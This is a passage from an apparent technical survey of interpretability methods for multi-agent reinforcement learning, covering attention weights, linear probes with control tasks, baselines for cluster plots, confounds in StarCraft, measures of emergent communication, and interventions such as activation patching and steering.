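The effect on behaviour was modest. On simulated household tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of five groups of tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, while success fell slightly in three others. A rival method, which uses attention to find and remove distracting parts of the image, lowered the average to 47.7%.

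If the same thing can happen in a team, training could make a Marine's policy more sensitive to a teammate's health without visibly changing its heatmap. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### When weights have tracked influence

Weights tracked influence best when each vector in the attention module came from a single input, as in text networks without an encoder that mixes words and in the policies that Kailas and colleagues trained. Published multi-agent designs meet this condition to different degrees. In Seier and colleagues' opinion model, the vector for a neighbour reflects little more than that neighbour's last guess, so it is clear what a weight on that vector refers to. In ACORM, a unit's role vector summarises everything the unit has seen, including its teammates.

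Attention weights are also better evidence when they are concentrated. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the input with the highest weight reliably had a much larger effect than a random one only when its weight was far higher. These experiments don't support drawing conclusions from small differences in weight, such as those in Qatten's heatmap of five Marines.

For attention weights to be informative, the task must also require attention, which researchers can check by training with equal attention weights. Even an accurate weight shows only the size of an influence, so a reader cannot tell whether a teammate attracts or repels an agent.

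Motokawa and Sugawara's scenes would suit a direct test. In one scene, an agent heads to the farther triangle when a competitor stands near the closer one. Researchers could set the attention weight on the competitor to zero, rescale the other weights and see whether the agent heads to the closer triangle. If it still heads to the farther one, the weight on the competitor does not explain the detour.

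## Probes and baselines for what internal vectors contain

Researchers can test an attention weight by setting it to zero, but they can't do the same with a t-SNE plot because t-SNE runs outside the network. Researchers usually use such a plot to support a claim about what the hidden states encode, such as information about injury. A probe can test that claim without the plot.

### Linear probes

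A linear probe multiplies each number in an internal vector by a weight and adds up the results. To test whether hidden states encode injury, researchers record battles, look up in the game whether each Marine is below half health, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{hurt}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for hurt Marines and low for healthy ones. Suppose the hidden state *h* has two numbers and the first follows health. With *w* = (−10, 0) and *b* = 5, a Marine with *h* = (0.2, 0.7) gets a probability of 0.95 and one with *h* = (0.9, 0.7) gets 0.02.

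A probe should be judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on vectors not used to fit it. Accuracy on the vectors used for fitting can be meaningless. With vectors of 128 numbers, a linear probe can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 129 vectors, as long as none is a weighted average of the others (negative weights included). For the ten units of the MMM2 squad at one moment, it can therefore fit all 1,024 possible labellings perfectly, including arbitrary ones.

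The held-out vectors should come from battles that are not in the training set. A Marine's hidden state changes little from one step to the next, so if researchers hold out random moments, nearly every test vector has a close copy in the training set. They also need to account for how common each label is, because if 80% of Marines are healthy, a probe that always predicts "healthy" is right 80% of the time. They can report the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hurt Marine a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

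### Control tasks

A probe can accurately predict a fact in new battles even when the vectors it reads don't contain that fact. Suppose the hidden states of Marines A, B and C contain only their index numbers, written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A and C usually lead the attack and are hurt in 90% of the recorded moments, while B stays back and is hurt in 10%. A probe with weights (1, −1, 1) classifies A and C as hurt and B as healthy, and is right about their current health 90% of the time.

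*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for such cases. In our example, researchers would toss a coin once for each Marine, keep that label for all battles, and train a second probe to predict it. If the label is "yes" for A and B and "no" for C, a probe with weights (1, 1, −1) predicts it correctly every time. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, here 90 − 100 = −10 points. The negative score is a clear sign that the probe may only be recognising the Marines.

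Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the internal vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, each word form had a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network probe, and vectors from ELMo's two layers with those from an untrained network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

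| Vectors from | Linear probe, real task | Linear probe, control | Small network, real task | Small network, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On the first layer, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the small network is also good at memorising arbitrary categories, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such a probe, did not reliably help. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

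The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard safeguard, but other papers have criticized the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task a poor match for real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model, and argues that control accuracy therefore doesn't measure only the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this objection, since the same linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on the control task, depending on the vectors. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the vectors make identity easy to read. If our three Marines' vectors also contained their exact health, the real and control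 probes would both score 100%, and selectivity would be zero even though the vectors encode injury.

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that failure shows only that a linear probe cannot recover the fact at that point in the network. Suppose two numbers in a Marine's vector, each 0 or 1, encode which of two enemies it is targeting and which its teammate is targeting. The two share a target when the numbers are equal. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, but a small network can classify all four.

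### Baselines for a cluster plot

Many cluster plots would be more informative with a few comparisons beside them, and the easiest comparison uses the raw observations. Suppose the trained hidden states, grouped by unit type, have a silhouette score of 0.40. If the observations already score 0.38, the network has mostly preserved the separation in its input. If they score 0.05, it has made unit type far more prominent. Researchers should compute these scores on the original vectors, not on the plotted coordinates.

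An untrained network of the same shape is a stricter baseline, since it shows what the architecture does to the inputs before any learning. Random weights can preserve clusters. Suppose a single layer turns an observation into *m* numbers, using independent normally distributed weights with mean 0 and variance 1/*m*. For two observations *x* and *y*, the squared distance between the outputs is on average $\lVert x - y\rVert^2$, and it typically varies around that value by a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$. For *m* = 128 that is 12.5%, so groups that are well separated in the observations stay separated. A real network has more layers and a memory, so this is only a rough guide.

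Clear published examples of clusters from untrained encoders are scarce, and several plots show no clusters before training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plots photographs of cats and cars using vectors of 16 numbers. The two classes are visibly mixed before training and form separate clumps after it. Even so, 62% of the images in the untrained network's plot had a nearest neighbour of their own class, compared with 78% after training. If the two classes are equally common, chance is about 50%, so the untrained vectors may hold some class information that is hard to see in the plot. In ROMA's plots of the MMM2 squad, the ten role vectors also start in random places. But those vectors have only three numbers, for which the typical variation $\sqrt{2/m}$ is 82%, so a random layer would scramble even well-separated observations.

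The closest published case, from Hewitt and Liang, uses probes rather than plots. Their untrained network came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer at predicting parts of speech, largely because its inputs were ELMo's trained word vectors. It fell further behind on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, scoring 79.9% against 84.5% for the second layer and 89.7% for the first. StarCraft observations are more like the inputs in the part-of-speech task than like photographs, since they list health and unit type as separate numbers. An untrained network is therefore an especially important baseline for plots of StarCraft teams.

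Training on meaningless labels can produce visible clusters. *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes networks trained to sort photographs into random classes. In the t-SNE plots, the training images formed distinct clusters that matched those classes. A version of ACORM trained with arbitrary groups might also produce a tidy plot of role vectors, and this possibility is another reason to train such a version.

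Shuffled labels show how much separation to expect by chance. Researchers reassign the labels to the vectors at random, recompute the silhouette score, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. With recorded battles, they should swap whole sequences of labels between battles. Twenty battles of 40 steps give each Marine 800 vectors, but these are closer to 20 independent observations than to 800, so shuffling the labels of individual steps underestimates the separation expected by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on whole sequences shuffled this way, with ten shuffles across three trained models. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, almost exactly what position in the sequence alone would give, while the real probes reached 100%.

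All these scores can change with the random seed used to train the team. If wounded Marines form a group in the plots of three teams out of five, a plot of any one team would give the wrong impression.

### Identity, last action and time step

Vectors may separate for a trivial reason even when they differ greatly from those of an untrained network. The cause may be index numbers, as in the example of Marines A, B and C, or unit type, because a Medivac and a Marine differ in health, position and behaviour all at once. Researchers probing for injury should therefore compare Marines with other Marines and, if the network receives index numbers, also compare each Marine with itself in other battles.

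Hidden states can cluster by an agent's last action, which is easy to overlook. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes t-SNE plots of single agents' hidden states at several stages of training. In a design that combines actions and observations by multiplication, the hidden states were still quite separated by action after 100,000 steps but mostly grouped by the state of the environment after 300,000. In a design that adds the two, they were still separated by action after 500,000 steps. A cluster of attacking Marines may therefore show only that the hidden states encode their last action.

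The most serious confound in StarCraft is probably time. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) compared policies that received the usual observations with policies that received only the agent's index number and the time step, apart from the list of currently available actions, which reveals which enemies are within shooting range. With MAPPO, a common method with a centralised critic, the two kinds of policy did equally well on four maps. With QMIX, the restricted policies also performed well on MMM2, but policies with the usual observations did much better on some of the harder maps. The restricted policies failed under both methods on only four of the benchmark's 14 maps.

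Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's future reward with every feature of the state and observations hidden. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of an episode, and peaked at about 15%. This suggests that battles on the same map follow much the same course, because the units always start in the same positions. Observations could still be useful, since choosing between two actions may depend on a difference of less than 5% in the estimate.

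If so, the time step predicts almost anything a researcher might look for in a hidden state. Suppose no Marine is hurt at step 5, half are hurt at step 20 and all are hurt at step 35. A probe that reads only the time step is right 100%, 50% and 100% of the time, or 83% overall. If a probe on the hidden vectors is right 85% of the time, that is almost no evidence that they encode injury. A plot that pools the three steps could also show a healthy clump and a hurt clump only because the vectors encode the time step. M2I2's plot, which Sun and colleagues shaded by time step, needs this kind of check, although Ellis and colleagues did not test its map.

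Research on language models offers a good example of this check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states at positions in a chain of reasoning to predict whether the model will reach the right answer. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate at every position but removes any other connection between states and labels. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

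For the squad, researchers would shuffle the "hurt" labels among Marines at the same step of different battles. In the example above, the control probe would still score 83%, and only accuracy above that would count. Researchers can also weaken the confound by using SMACv2, a benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built in response to their findings. It randomises starting positions and unit types, and policies that knew only the time step and their index failed on all its maps.

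### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) supports its t-SNE plot of a team agent with much more evidence than most later papers provide. The researchers trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each team of two tries to steal the other's flag and bring it home. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens, and the maps changed from game to game, which made it harder for a policy to succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

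The plot shows an agent's hidden states during play, coloured by combinations of facts such as who has the flags, whether the agent is waiting to re-enter the game and what kind of room it is in. States of the same colour form clusters, which are less coherent in the corresponding plot for an agent trained by playing against itself.

Jaderberg and colleagues then asked 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", each for five different times from shortly before the present to shortly after it, making 200 in total. They trained a linear probe for each question on 4.5 million game situations, balanced the yes and no cases, and used separate episodes for training and testing. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached an AUROC of 91%, compared with 70% for the agent trained by self-play. They also ran the probes on an untrained agent and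 at several stages of training. Information about the agent's own base appeared first, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later information about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation. Poupart and colleagues recommend using probes this way on whole teams, to track when each agent's abilities emerge or disappear.

The probes support the second claim, about encoding, far better than the plot could. The clusters may still have a simple explanation. The screen displays the status of the flags, and on indoor maps the walls are red or blue in the bases, grey in empty rooms and yellow in corridors, so some of the colours in the plot may match what is on the screen at that moment. A probe trained on the raw pixels would have helped to check this. Probes for past events, such as whether the agent recently saw its teammate, give better evidence that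 the hidden states hold more than the current image.

The paper also reports single neurons that match a fact, including one that was active exactly when the teammate held the flag. A neuron qualified if a simple threshold on its activity predicted the fact with more than 97% accuracy. This criterion is demanding for common facts but not for rare ones. If a teammate held the flag only 2% of the time, answering "no" every time would be 98% accurate.

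Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent "has knowledge of" a fact if a linear probe predicts it accurately. This definition requires only that the agent's hidden state encode the fact. The paper does not test whether deleting the flag information from the hidden state changes how the agent plays.

### Measuring behaviour instead of naming roles

Researchers can also test a claim that agents have divided up the work by measuring what the agents do. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies simple measures to agents that gather food and robots that move shelves in a warehouse. One is the entropy of each policy's action probabilities, which is high when the policy gives its actions similar probabilities. Another is how much each policy changes between updates. A third, called task switching, counts how often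 an agent takes each action during evaluation.

In their case studies, Khlifi and colleagues found that agents on a team had similar profiles, which they attribute to shared parameters. They conclude that the agents had learned similar or redundant policies. Unlike the reward curves, their measures also showed that the successful methods in the warehouse relied heavily on one action that a weaker method used much less. However, the detailed comparison in the food-gathering game uses only one of the ten random seeds they trained with.

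The formula for task switching applies a softmax to the action counts, which exaggerates differences if the counts are not rescaled first. An agent that attacks 30 times and moves 25 times would score 0.993 for attacking and 0.007 for moving. The actions' shares of the total count, 0.55 and 0.45, are easier to interpret.

Action counts can also miss a division of labour. If one robot serves the left half of a warehouse and another the right half, both may turn and move forward equally often. The opposite error is possible too, because two Marines with identical policies will act differently if only one of them has an enemy in range. To separate policy from circumstances, researchers can present both agents with the same set *B* of recorded histories and average the difference between their action probabilities:

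$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h \in B} \text{TVD}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid h),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

TVD, again the total variation distance, is 0 when the agents' action probabilities are identical and 1 when the agents never choose the same action. For two Marines that share all parameters and receive no index numbers, $D_{ij}$ is exactly zero, so any roles they have must come from their different histories. Such roles can still be real, but a researcher who says that one Marine "has become" a scout should be able to say what in its history made it one.

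A diversity score does not show that the division of labour is useful, since a team can be diverse because one of its members is incompetent. But readers can compare the score across seeds and methods, which is hard to do with a label such as "attackers" beside a cluster.

### Sparse autoencoder features in Diplomacy

Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders to analyse the long texts produced by teams built on language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as royal titles.

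In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray one another. They then ran transcripts of its games through a different model, a version of Google's Gemma, and extracted about 262,000 possible features from Gemma's internal vectors. The features therefore describe the text that the agent wrote and are not evidence of what Qwen3's own vectors encode.

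The researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training, and had a language model group related ones into hypotheses. One was that the agent increasingly adopts the manner of Napoleon. To test each hypothesis, they gave language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came first. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the judges' answers for 26 of 29 grouped hypotheses, 9 of 20 based on single features, and 3 of 14 that a language model had written from summaries of the games.

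The hypotheses helped human readers less. Three experts rated those from summaries the most helpful, with an average of 0.90 out of 1, but when 32 volunteers tried the excerpt task with 18 hypotheses, only one from the summaries improved their accuracy. The experts' ratings measured plausibility, which predicted usefulness poorly here. Among the hypotheses based on features, one about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign words.

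Yan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on 20 features to tell whether a game came from a training run that succeeded or one that stalled. Its AUROC reached 0.8 at the sixth batch of games, three batches before the rewards diverged. The difference came from one feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. This is a plausible and useful early warning, but with only one run of each kind, a probe will succeed using any habit that differs between them, harmful or not. Showing that it detects bad runs in general would require many runs, with whole runs held out for testing.

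Yan and colleagues tested whether the behaviours they found help an agent win by describing ten of them in the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 agent. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The published test statistic of 2.91 fits 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten games per condition, which would give a statistic of about 2.1 and make the result borderline significant. They acknowledge that adding all ten behaviours at once does not show which of them matters.

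Sparse autoencoders need the same baselines as cluster plots. Yan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues whose title states that the method can "interpret" randomly initialised transformers. A feature with a clear description is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned anything.

### What a high score leaves open

A probe for injury that passes every control so far may still be detecting something correlated with injury. Suppose that in 85% of cases, a Marine is either hurt with an enemy nearby or healthy with no enemy nearby. Hidden states that encode only the enemy's distance will then give the probe 85% accuracy, even on new battles. Comparing Marines at the same time step does not remove this correlation, so researchers have to remove it in the simulator by placing hurt and healthy Marines beside an enemy equally often. On those battles, a probe that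 uses only distance falls to 50% accuracy.

High scores also don't always come with good performance. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) used t-SNE to plot the features that several methods had learned for navigating a maze. The plots for two methods clearly reproduced the maze's shape, but their agents performed poorly, while another method had an unreadable plot and an agent that performed well. The first two methods' features evidently contained information about position that the agents could not use well.

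A probe is trained separately from the policy, so it may pick out information that the policy ignores. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) evolved a network to drive a simulated racing car, then froze its encoder and trained a decoder to reconstruct the track from the encoder's output. The decoder succeeded with the evolved encoder and failed with a random one, so evolution had made the encoder preserve information about the track. But as the paper says, a low reconstruction error "does not directly explain" how the network uses that information to drive.

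## Interventions that test whether agents use what they encode

Agents may not use information that a probe can read. In the clearest multi-agent example, from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents whose messages predicted the sender's next action, but the receivers almost entirely ignored those messages.

### Messages without listeners

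The agents play matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination. Before acting, each agent sends one symbol to the other. Both agents see all the rewards, which change at random every round. Lowe and colleagues used games with two, four and eight actions per agent and four, six and ten possible symbols. The agents' interests partly overlap, so an agent could benefit from announcing its move.

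An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or actions, which means the messages encode information about them. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, which means its policy uses that message.

One common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

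$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The score is zero if the message gives no information about the action. The trained agents scored 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 in the three game sizes, while random messages scored below 0.02. A plot of messages against actions also showed that one agent's messages clearly indicated its next move.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. For a single game, the calculation has four steps:

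1. Hold fixed everything the listener observes except the message.
2. Insert each possible message *m* in turn and record the listener's action probabilities, $\pi(a \mid o, m)$.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each message by the probability $p(m)$ that the speaker sends it. Call the result $\bar\pi(a)$.
4. Compute how far the probabilities for each message depart from that average:

$$CIC = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o, m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

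The final score is the average over many games. Suppose a speaker sends two messages equally often. If the listener attacks with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, the score is 0.37. If it attacks with probability 0.9 after both, the score is zero.

Comparing within each game matters because an older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools messages and actions from all games and can miss real communication. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. Because the rewards are random, the best reply to "I will play 1" is action 1 in half of the games and action 2 in the other half. The pooled measure is then zero, although the listener relies on the message.

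Changing the message had practically no effect on the listener in 89%, 98% and 99.9% of test games, depending on their size. The published averages (1.408, 1.797 and 2.303) apparently include a constant that makes them look high. The lowest values in the same table are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, which are the numbers of possible messages. Subtracting these logarithms from the averages leaves 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000.

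The formula gives a score of zero when the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation, even if the listener would react strongly to a different one. Weighting all messages equally would avoid this problem.

Lowe and colleagues also trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents had nothing to gain from signalling, but their speaker consistency was about the same as before (0.20, 0.49 and 0.60), and so were their rewards.

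The cause was the network's architecture, in which two linear output layers, one for actions and one for messages, read the same hidden layer. Lowe and colleagues used PCA to plot that hidden layer over 100 games, and the points grouped by the agent's next action. This is expected because a linear output layer can choose the right action only if the hidden layer separates the cases. A message output that reads the same layer will then tend to send different symbols before different actions, even if its weights are random. Two ablations support this explanation. Agents whose message output was never trained still scored 0.17, 0.43 and 0.69, while agents with separate networks for actions and messages scored only 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02. The PCA plot alone would have been weak evidence, but it suggested an explanation that the ablations could have refuted.

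The receivers had little reason to use the messages. Probes predicted the other agent's action about as well without its message as with it, because the reward tables already contained most of the same information. The receivers' weights on messages were about as large as those on the rewards, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed that the messages went unused.

These games are tiny, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim the failure is common. They expect it to be possible wherever actions and messages share layers, as they often do. Agents that remembered the previous five rounds showed the same pattern.

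Removing the communication channel is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out that a resulting drop in success does little to prove that the agents used messages, because the channel's extra capacity may have helped them learn without carrying any. They also describe a game in which agents did use messages. A sender saw two photographs and sent a symbol that told a receiver which one to pick. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise, the trained agents did nearly as well, so the symbols probably encoded a comparison of shallow visual properties rather than the names of things like dogs and cars.

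### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can edit the game state, to test the popular reading that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. They slid the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency map still did not mirror the original.

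This refutes the claim that the saliency map reveals a general habit of aiming at tunnels, though the agent may still aim at one sometimes. The Breakout experiment measured only the map, and a direct test of aiming would also record where the agent sends the ball.

Saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, nearly always highlight the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers, and measured the effects on saliency and reward. All four changes altered the agent's reward over time, often because it died early, so the policy does use the displayed score. But the score's saliency stayed close to the original throughout. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and the maps could not be used to predict which changes would hurt the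 agent most.

The researchers had also noticed that enemies seemed more salient when they were close. In 1,000 recorded frames, no enemy's distance correlated with its saliency more strongly than −0.30. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern was mostly a mistaken impression from viewing the saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues did not test attention maps, so these figures don't measure how often attention misleads. But researchers can apply the same method to attention by editing the game, letting the network recompute its attention weights, and recording both the weights and the action, much as Motokawa and Sugawara did with their scenes. Comparing the weights with the action is informative only if the acting policy contains the attention module.

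Editing a game has pitfalls too. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes something else that matters. For instance, moving a Marine away from an enemy may also move it away from the Medivac. They also warn against repeated interventions on recurrent agents, which have memory. If researchers restore a hurt Marine's health mid-battle, the agent's hidden state may still contain the earlier injury.

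### Overwriting a named concept

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, designed a policy that makes internal interventions easy to interpret. Each agent first estimates a list of named facts, such as its teammate's position and orientation, and then chooses its action from those estimates alone:

$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(a \mid \hat c_i)$$

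Training combines the usual reward-based loss with a penalty for wrong estimates. Grupen and colleagues report that policies trained this way earn about as much reward as ordinary ones. After training, researchers can overwrite one estimate and measure how much reward the team loses.

The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes experiments that include a cooking game in which both sides of the kitchen have ingredients and tools, so two cooks can either cooperate or work separately. In one trained team, one cook fetched tomatoes while the other handled dishes. Overwriting all of each cook's estimates about its teammate made this team's reward collapse. In another team, the cooks worked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not reduce their reward.

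Overwriting the estimates one at a time showed that the cooperating cooks relied almost entirely on the estimate of their teammate's orientation. The effect persisted when the replacement orientations came from recorded play, so it is unlikely to have come only from unfamiliar inputs. Teams retrained without the orientation estimate came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup, which shows that relying on orientation was a convention of particular teams rather than a requirement of the task.

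The thesis also uses overwriting to find lazy agents. If an agent contributes to the team, overwriting its estimates of its own position and orientation should reduce the reward. In a team where one cook never moved, overwriting that cook's estimates had no effect. When only one cook was productive but the two shared a workspace, overwriting the unproductive cook's estimates had a small but noticeable effect, perhaps because a cook with wrong estimates can get in the other's way.

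In a game of Capture the Flag, the same method suggested that one agent was defending and another was attacking. The first lost reward only when researchers overwrote its estimates of itself, the opposing attacker or its own flag. The second relied on its estimates of both flags and all the other agents. Researchers confirmed both roles by watching the games.

However, teammates can coordinate without using information about one another. An earlier chapter of the thesis describes three pursuers that could not see each other but caught a fleeing target because each always approached from its own fixed angle. Overwriting estimates about teammates would not reveal this coordination, since these agents had no such estimates. The method detects coordination that depends on observing a teammate during the game, but not coordination by a fixed convention learned in training.

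The effect of overwriting concepts also depends on which part of the system uses them. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses concepts to divide credit among agents, so overwriting them after training would not change what the agents do unless their policies also receive them.

### Patching, steering and removing directions

Most policies have no named estimates to overwrite, so researchers have to alter the internal vectors directly. Poupart and colleagues proposed doing this for multi-agent teams in 2025 but reported no experiments. The clearest tests since then involve language models that play games or answer questions alongside other agents.

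In activation patching, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines it, researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. They then repeat the corrupted run but insert the clean run's internal vector at one layer and position. With *M* as a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect is

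$$M(h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(h_\ell^{\text{corrupted}})$$

If the probability of the right answer is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) patches ten layers of a language model that answers questions after seeing up to four other agents give wrong answers. It uses 400 questions for each condition. Wherever the other agents had lowered the model's accuracy, the accuracy restored by patching rose between layers 14 and 18. When no other agent was wrong, patching had almost no effect, as expected. The results show that something important happens in those layers, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that a single circuit is responsible in all conditions, because different mechanisms could occupy the same layers.

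Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes its steering vectors from probes that read facts such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card from the model's hidden states. Pushing the hidden state along these directions changed the model's actions only weakly. The model may encode its opponent's situation but make little use of it, or the probe may have found a direction that is good for prediction but differs from the one the model uses. In one game, steering did no better than chance, and the paper suggests that its choice of vector may be the reason.

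Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, removed a direction while two language models were playing each other. They studied switching, in which a player changes its action from one round to the next. Across four games and four models, players switched in 64% of cases without communication and in 19% when they exchanged a one-sentence message before each round.

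For two of the models, Qwen and Falcon, the researchers averaged the hidden states that followed cooperative messages and those that followed selfish ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gave a direction *d*. In new games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they removed that direction before every choice of action:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), then *h′* is (0, 4). Removing the component of *h* along *d* at layer 22 of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%. The model still strongly favored one action at each step, but the favored action kept alternating, so the model had not simply become erratic.

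Lorè and colleagues let each game continue after the altered choices, because one player's action becomes part of the other's next input. A test on recorded games would have missed the later effects. But they did not repeat the experiment with a random direction, so they cannot rule out that removing other directions would also disrupt play. The two kinds of message also recommend different actions, so *d* may represent the recommended action rather than the attitude behind it.

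Their tests on recorded games show that averages can also mislead by hiding how strongly a message's effect depends on the partner's last move. In Falcon, unrelated text reduced expected switching by an average of 4.8 points and the partner's real message reduced it by 4.4, as if the content did not matter. When the researchers varied both the message and the move, replacing a cooperative message with a selfish one in Gemma shifted expected switching by 12 points in one direction after one move and by 24 points in the opposite direction after the other.

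### Influence that passes through the game

Agents can also influence one another without messages, by changing the situation their teammates face. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a variant of the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit among players.

They carry out the agents' simultaneous actions one at a time, in a random order. Each time an agent *i* has moved, they recompute the policies of the set *C* of teammates whose turn is still to come, and measure how much more certain those teammates have become:

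$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j \in C} \big[H(\pi_j \text{ before}) - H(\pi_j \text{ after})\big]$$

Here *H* is the entropy of a teammate's action probabilities. Suppose a teammate gives five actions equal probability before *i* moves, then gives one action 0.8 and the others 0.05 each afterward. The teammate's entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.78, so *i* gets a credit of 0.83. The final score averages over time steps and over the action orders in which at least one agent acts after *i*.

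In a foraging game, three agents must surround the same apple to collect it. When one of them moved next to an apple, the others became more certain where to go, and their expected reward rose. In a game of tag, however, approaching predators made the prey more certain what to do, presumably because it had to flee, while its expected reward fell. Greater certainty therefore doesn't always mean that an agent has been helped. Entropy, which measures uncertainty, can also stay the same when a teammate switches from a firm "left" to a firm "right", so Selmonaj and colleagues add measures that compare the action probabilities directly.

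The method shows that one agent's actions affect another's policy, but not which internal information is responsible. It can help researchers decide which pairs of agents to examine more closely.

### From a cluster to a prediction

None of these experiments tests a t-SNE cluster of role vectors, but they suggest how to test one. If researchers label a cluster "retreating units", they could give an attacking Marine the role vector of a Marine in that cluster. The attacking Marine should then become more likely to retreat, if the label is right and the policy uses the role vector.

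Swapping role vectors can test whether agents use them only if the acting policy receives the role vector, as in ROMA. If ACORM's pseudocode is right, its acting policy does not receive the vector, so its units would act exactly the same after any swap.

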